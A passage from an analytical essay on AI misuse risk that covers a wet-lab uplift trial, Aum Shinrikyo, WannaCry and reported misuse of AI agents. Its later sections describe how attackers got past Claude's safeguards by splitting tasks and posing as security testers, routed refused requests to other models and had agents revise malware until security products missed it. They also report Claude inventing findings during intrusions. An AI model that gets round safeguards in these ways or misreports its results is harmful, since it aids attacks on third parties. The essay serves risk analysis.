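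The shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle to a proper comparison than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR's post gives for developing one leading set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, so even a well-run trial would test models that were already being replaced.

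### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The question was how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

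| | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected an information uplift of 15 percentage points. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, even though virologists knew the work best. They may have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

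The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that the risk depended partly on novices' laboratory skills, but also on many other factors.

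The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from wrong advice. The reanalysis suggests that better advice could double the number of people who assembled the DNA. If completions of all three tasks rose in proportion, about 10% of the AI group would succeed, close to the forecast for 2030, without any improvement in practical skills. A repeat with only 153 people would probably not detect an increase of that size.

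## Failed and flawed attacks before AI agents

The novices in Active Site's trial could repeat a failed task as often as they liked, because nobody was trying to stop them. People planning an attack have to pay for each failure and keep it hidden. Two well-documented cases from before AI agents show that attackers can still do harm after failed attempts or with a badly made weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released biological weapons that hurt nobody, but it later killed people with nerve gas. WannaCry, a crude piece of malicious software, disrupted hospitals across England within a day.

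### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted the end of the world and later decided that the cult should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult spent millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

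Much of the evidence about the cult's failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

In early 1990 the cult drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying what it hoped was a deadly toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 the cult released what it hoped was anthrax, again without harming anyone, then tried the first toxin again and failed.

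The cult used its first weapon despite good evidence that it did not work. Tests on mice had shown no effect, and a member who fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. One reason the cult went ahead may be that senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. The cult ignored its own test results, which counts against the sceptical argument's assumption that people catch more mistakes than agents do.

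More attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped Aum's biological programme. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome any one of its problems, another would have stopped it. By contrast, a single repair can rescue an AI agent's run.

The cult survived these failures partly because the police were, in the study's words, "remarkably lax". After one release in 1993, neighbours complained of the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack two years later. The failures may also have protected the cult, because attacks that hurt nobody gave the police no injuries to investigate.

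Even so, fear of the police set the cult back considerably. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

### The sarin attacks

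The cult had been working on chemical weapons all along, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. In 1994 members released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto, trying to kill three judges hearing a case against the cult. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News's account of the study. The police did not connect the attack with Aum.

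On 20 March 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, serious injuries were limited, and analysts have blamed the crude method of release for the attack falling short of the catastrophe the cult wanted. The programme survived its earlier failures and ended only after this attack, the cult's most successful, when police raided its compounds.

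Both sides of the dispute can use this history. The cult kept going through at least four years of failure and still killed people, so a group can survive a very unreliable weapons programme. But the harm from its sarin attacks was serious but not catastrophic. The attacks fell far short of what the cult had planned, and poor execution was probably a large part of the reason.

Danzig and his co-authors compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in a line that CNAS (2011) quoted when it released the study: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded." The comparison describes the risk these groups pose to the world better than it describes Aum's own attempts. Every pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has some chance of firing, but Aum's biological weapons seem to have had almost no chance of working, however often the cult used them, and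 Aum succeeded by putting its effort into a different weapon.

### Skill and organisation

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, offers a broader explanation for failures like Aum's. She argues that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee a biological weapon. Success depends on how a programme organises its work, how well its managers run it and whether its staff pass on what they learn. Secrecy makes all of this harder, because people in a hidden programme cannot talk freely even to one another.

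Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who worked on the American and Soviet programmes. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

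On this account, a failed attempt can still be useful because the people who made it learn from it. The formula for repeated attempts leaves out this learning, since it gives every attempt the same chance of success. But learning builds up only if a team keeps working on the same problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that changes organism after a failure, as Aum did, largely starts again.

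She also found that experts underestimate these difficulties. A former Soviet weapons scientist told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon. When she asked him to go through the stages one at a time, he kept thinking of more skills they would need, and he began to doubt his first answer. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial may have made a similar mistake.

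Her argument supports the sceptics' premise that such projects are long and fragile. It gives less support to their conclusion that advice is worth more than execution, because a model that supplies information won't remove the main obstacle if that obstacle was never a lack of information. Advice on troubleshooting might still help, though.

There are two reasons to be careful with the argument. First, the American and Soviet governments wanted dependable military weapons, while a terrorist group may settle for much less. Second, Aum made its sarin under the same leader, with the same secrecy and habit of exaggerating progress, so bad organisation can't fully explain its biological failures. The difficulty of the task must also have mattered, and Danzig's team concluded that biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists to make than chemical ones.

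### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It spread by itself between vulnerable machines. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's spending. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, then head of that office, as calling it "a relatively unsophisticated attack".

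The attack made little money for its size. The software gave its makers no dependable way to match a payment to the victim who had sent it. Officials told the National Audit Office that no part of England's National Health Service (NHS) paid.

The NHS still suffered badly, although it was not a specific target. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England. It locked 34 of them out of their devices, and the other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

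That evening a security researcher stopped the software from locking more devices by registering a web address that it tried to contact. He did not know that this would work as a kill switch. Over the following months, officials found another 21 trusts whose systems had tried to contact the address but had not been locked, though some may only have been doing security checks. If all 21 were infected after the kill switch was activated, at least 55 trusts would have been locked out without it, instead of 34.

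A crude attack can do a great deal of damage when its one essential part works and the defences are poor. WannaCry had flaws in how it collected money and stayed active, but it spread well enough because so many organisations had left the same weakness open. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's central computer systems, had warned organisations in March and April to update their machines. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

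### The cost of a failed attempt

Aum took years to make a few attempts, and each one used up money, materials and staff time. According to a rule of thumb from Danzig's team, quoted by Fox News, makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. A group whose work is slower can make fewer attempts before it runs out of money or is stopped.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 5% chance of success each time it attempts a physical project. Twenty independent attempts would give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt takes three months, the group has to stay free and funded for five years. If every failure also carries a 5% chance that the police stop the group for good, its chance of success within twenty attempts falls to 45%.

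Software is different because its makers can test it in private, fix it and test it again within minutes. Once it works, copying it takes almost no effort, and it can spread even if it fails on most of the machines it reaches. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect a thousand others and fails with 99% of them. It still infects ten, each of those infects ten more, and the fifth round alone adds 100,000 computers if enough vulnerable ones are left. Aum's attacks could not spread this way, so after Matsumoto the group had to prepare and carry out the Tokyo attack separately.

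Copying has a drawback for the attacker because every copy has the same flaws. A single web address stopped every copy of WannaCry that could reach it from locking devices. Aum's attacks were separate and could not all be stopped this way, but the arrest of its leaders had much the same effect.

The advantage of copying also depends on what an attacker wants an AI agent to do. It applies when the agent writes malicious software, but an agent that breaks into one company's network has to exploit that network's particular weaknesses, and its success may be of little use against a company with different ones.

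### How far two cases can support a general claim

These two cases are enough to disprove the claims that repeated failure always stops an attacker and that a badly made weapon is harmless. But they are famous because they did harm, so they can't show how often attackers overcome repeated failure. That would require a count of all the groups that tried.

Most of the groups that tried and gave up are probably missing from the record. If Aum had disbanded at the end of 1993, its biological attacks might never have come to light, because nobody had fallen ill and the police had not tested their samples. Even after the arrests, the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties. According to Bleek, nobody seems to have questioned the key members in detail about the biological work before Danzig's team did. Failed software attacks are probably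 missing too, because officials rarely investigate a program that never spreads beyond a few machines.

These gaps make persistence look more successful than it is. If 20 groups had worked as Aum did and 19 had quietly given up, the historical record would include only the one that killed people. But the gaps also make it hard to know how many groups have tried, so the small number of known attacks is weak evidence that few people want to carry one out.

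Few groups have as much money as Aum had or face such inattentive police, and Japan has since tightened its laws. But Bleek attributes the cult's biological failures as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group may be more competent. He also advises caution in generalising from one case, especially one this strange.

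## Recorded misuse of AI agents

Aum's members had to carry out their attacks themselves, and WannaCry's makers relied on a program that could only repeat fixed steps. Attackers can now hand much of their work to an AI agent. Since late 2025, AI companies and governments have published accounts of attackers doing this. The accounts give some idea of how much attackers delegate, how often they step in, and what happens when the agent is wrong. Most concern computer intrusions, where an agent can do nearly all the work.

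### The first large campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Over ten days Anthropic traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

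The group had built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The software also tracked the progress of each attack, so the model did not have to stay coherent over a long operation on its own. Each task looked like routine security work, and the operators told Claude that they were testing their clients' defences. This got them past Claude's safeguards until the persistence of the activity exposed them.

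Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the break-ins, without help. People chose the targets. After that they mainly decided whether to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic gives typical times for two stages:

| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
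| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The operator accounts for only about 3–5% of the combined time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed more of the effort across the whole campaign, 10–20%, perhaps because someone also had to set up each attack and persuade Claude to cooperate.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A program can test a password in a second, but only someone who knows the subject will recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public.

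The campaign is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a person who repairs one or two steps makes up for many of an agent's errors. The group also attacked many targets instead of one target many times, which the arithmetic did not cover. If "a handful" means five, the group got into one target in six. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would have a 99.6% chance of at least one success, but the chance of getting into any particular target would be only 17%. Such an agent is reliable enough for a spy who would accept any of 30 victims, but not for someone who has to disable one specific power station.

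### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have helped others look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do.

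The 80–90% figure deserves particular caution because Anthropic inferred Claude's independence partly from the speed and volume of its requests, and because the share depends on what counts as a unit of work. A count of actions, for example, could give a thousand automatic password tests more weight than the one human decision that made the attack worth attempting. The group also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and hackers automated such tools long before language models existed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI.

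Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These later incidents do not confirm Anthropic's percentages, but they make the broader doubt harder to maintain because they show that agents can get into systems that were not built for testing.

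### Campaigns with less human help

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published technical traces for several cases. It found that the methods it had seen in one state-sponsored group had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone.

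Three of the later campaigns can be set beside the one from 2025:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Successes reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | About 30 | "A handful" |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 | Access to at least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email taken from at least 8 |

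The rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's definitions of a target and a success varied. Still, every group failed against most of its targets and carried on.

The activist, acting alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. For a month the campaign ran entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers, so those customers paid for the failed attempts. The activist seriously violated many people's privacy by taking an estimated 12–26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and building a site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

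The Russian group used agents to keep its malware from being detected. The agents tested the malware against security products and changed it until none recognised it. The group could therefore tell quickly and dependably whether each attempt had worked, and the agents could fail in private as often as necessary. But evading security products is a narrower skill than moving undetected through a monitored network, and agents have done poorly in tests of the wider skill.

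Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. After breaking into one software company, an attacker used agents to collect login credentials for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

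The operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI. This is some evidence against the view that only an expert supervisor can get much out of an unreliable agent. But the operators were experienced criminals who knew which data would sell, and a novice might not know that.

A Russian-speaking criminal found an attack that worked against one AI company, then tried it on about thirty others in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not released, and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. Easily repeated attacks are good for finding poorly protected victims, but they may be of little use against one well-protected target.

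People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. None of the break-ins involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so the attackers used weaker agents than those that now complete whole simulated attacks.

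### The rise in attacks from September 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks by AI agents in a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) summarises its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with software that security professionals had designed for testing defences. Compared with people working without such software, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers.

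The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. Yet it also described the software as "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because an agent can provide execution uplift without providing new information. The attackers could already have learned about the weaknesses and downloaded the tools, but most lacked the time and patience to try every possibility against every target.

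For attacks like these, execution seems to add more than advice, contrary to the sceptics' view. But the NCSC did not measure how much advice alone would have added. A beginner who has never heard of a freely available tool could still benefit from a model that recommends it and explains how it works.

The NCSC found that the agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that future versions might be stealthier. It also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue.

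American officials have focused on ARTEX, an open-source agent for testing network security. According to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers were using ARTEX by August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to obtaining high-level access in less than three hours. The FBI also concluded that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. The developer withdrew the program in October, but other people had already copied it.

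On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to all tools of its kind. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated" attacks and dates campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors to October or earlier. In the title, "super intelligence" means AI in general, not machines cleverer than people. An executive order requires federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

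### What officials have counted

Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a number of incidents. The FBI's December notice names no victims, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency says only that it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The figures that do exist measure other things:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
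| About 67,000 people | Victims of data theft from South Korean financial institutions | How much of the attack ARTEX carried out |
| More than 2,250 customer accounts | Attempted sign-ins after a breach at a backup service | How many attempts succeeded |
| 8,427 control panels | ARTEX installations visible on the internet between June and late November | How many belonged to attackers |

The first two figures come from the FBI's November alert. The third comes from ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which notes that some of the installations belong to researchers and professional testers. About 90% of the installations first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program, so the withdrawal did not stop it from spreading, and the publicity may have helped it spread.

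The timing of the rise is also uncertain. On 22 September Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported much the same on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC said that a marked rise had begun in September. Organisations may have taken weeks to discover the attacks and work out how the intruders had operated. Or AI-assisted attacks may have risen more than the total because some attackers were only switching tools. Without counts from before and after, it is impossible to say how much of the increase is additional harm.

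Investigators also have to decide whether an agent was responsible. The FBI looks for very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly discovered passwords. ARTEX may also leave its own name in the labels it sends to a server. But attackers can replace such labels with innocent words, as Constantin (2026) notes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Investigators will therefore identify careless attackers more easily than careful ones. They may also blame an agent for what an ordinary script did, since scripts can also send rapid bursts of requests.

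Fraud statistics have the same problem. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI had confirmed AI's involvement in only $632 million of that, about 7%. The FBI thinks the true share could be higher, because victims may not recognise AI-generated material. But the figure would also be low if most of the fraudsters hadn't used AI.

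### Scientists with risky biological projects

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists' use of Claude could have supported biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and work of this kind can also lead to vaccines and medicines.

| Subject | Claude's help | Effect of Anthropic's filters |
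| --- | --- | --- |
| A mosquito-borne virus | Later, editing research documents | Blocked the original requests, for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software for optimising them | Largely let the work proceed |
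| Bacterial and viral proteins | Redesign by computer, and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

Claude mostly advised and wrote in the first three cases. In the two toxin projects, it also did some of the scientific work on a computer, which is closer to execution. Anthropic does not describe an agent carrying out a laboratory experiment in any of the five cases. They therefore fit the sceptics' view that biological misuse of AI is a matter of getting advice, but this may be because most agents can't do laboratory work rather than because they are unreliable.

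All of the users were working scientists, which matters more than how many messages they sent. They could judge an experimental plan and reject a bad one, unlike the novices in Active Site's trial, many of whom kept using the wrong pieces of DNA. The scientists mainly saved time. Anthropic judged that the bird-flu researcher received mostly clerical help and only limited uplift, partly because the filters had kept the work on weak models. A grant application written in an hour may save an expert weeks, but it would not enable someone without a laboratory or training to carry out the proposed work.

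The case of the mosquito-borne virus shows that a refusal or a ban may do little to hinder a determined user. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform's developer arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

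The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates the cases the article describes. Anthropic's filters let much of the work through, and the company was unsure what the scientists were trying to achieve. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

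### A failed rocket test

One of Anthropic's cases combined advice, execution and physical work. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. It assigned programming to one copy of Claude, research to another and code review to a third. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise, and it hid its purpose by spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

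The group then fired a rocket in a field test, which appears to have failed. Within hours its members had gone back to using Claude as an adviser, asking it what had gone wrong. The agent could revise the software as often as they liked, but each real test required them to build and launch something. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever produced a working weapon. The ban may not have ended the programme, though, because there is evidence that they had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude.

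### Gaps and biases in the records

An AI company sees only what its own customers do, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic also cut the operations short, so nobody knows what the activist or the Yemeni engineers would have achieved with another six months of Claude's help.

Victims notice an attack that steals their data or shuts down a system, but they may never notice one that fails after an hour. If investigators relied only on victims' reports, agents would look far more reliable than they are. Those reports also omit successful attacks that victims never detected.

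Neither kind of record includes a control group, and no one has measured how often the same people would have broken into the same organisations without an agent. Anthropic judges that some of these campaigns would once have required teams of skilled operators, which is plausible given how many victims one person handled. There is much stronger evidence that attackers tolerate failure, because establishing this only requires seeing them fail repeatedly and continue.

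None of these accounts describes mass deaths or the lasting loss of an essential service. The agents' unreliability may be part of the reason, but so may the attackers' aims. Most of the intruders wanted money or information, and a spy with access to a ministry's email has good reason to keep it running. Those aims are only partly reassuring, since the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals that nobody had specifically targeted.

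The absence of a catastrophe would be better evidence if these tools had been available for longer. ARTEX came out in July 2026. If agents like it caused a catastrophe once every two years on average, there would still be about an 81% chance of none in the first five months.
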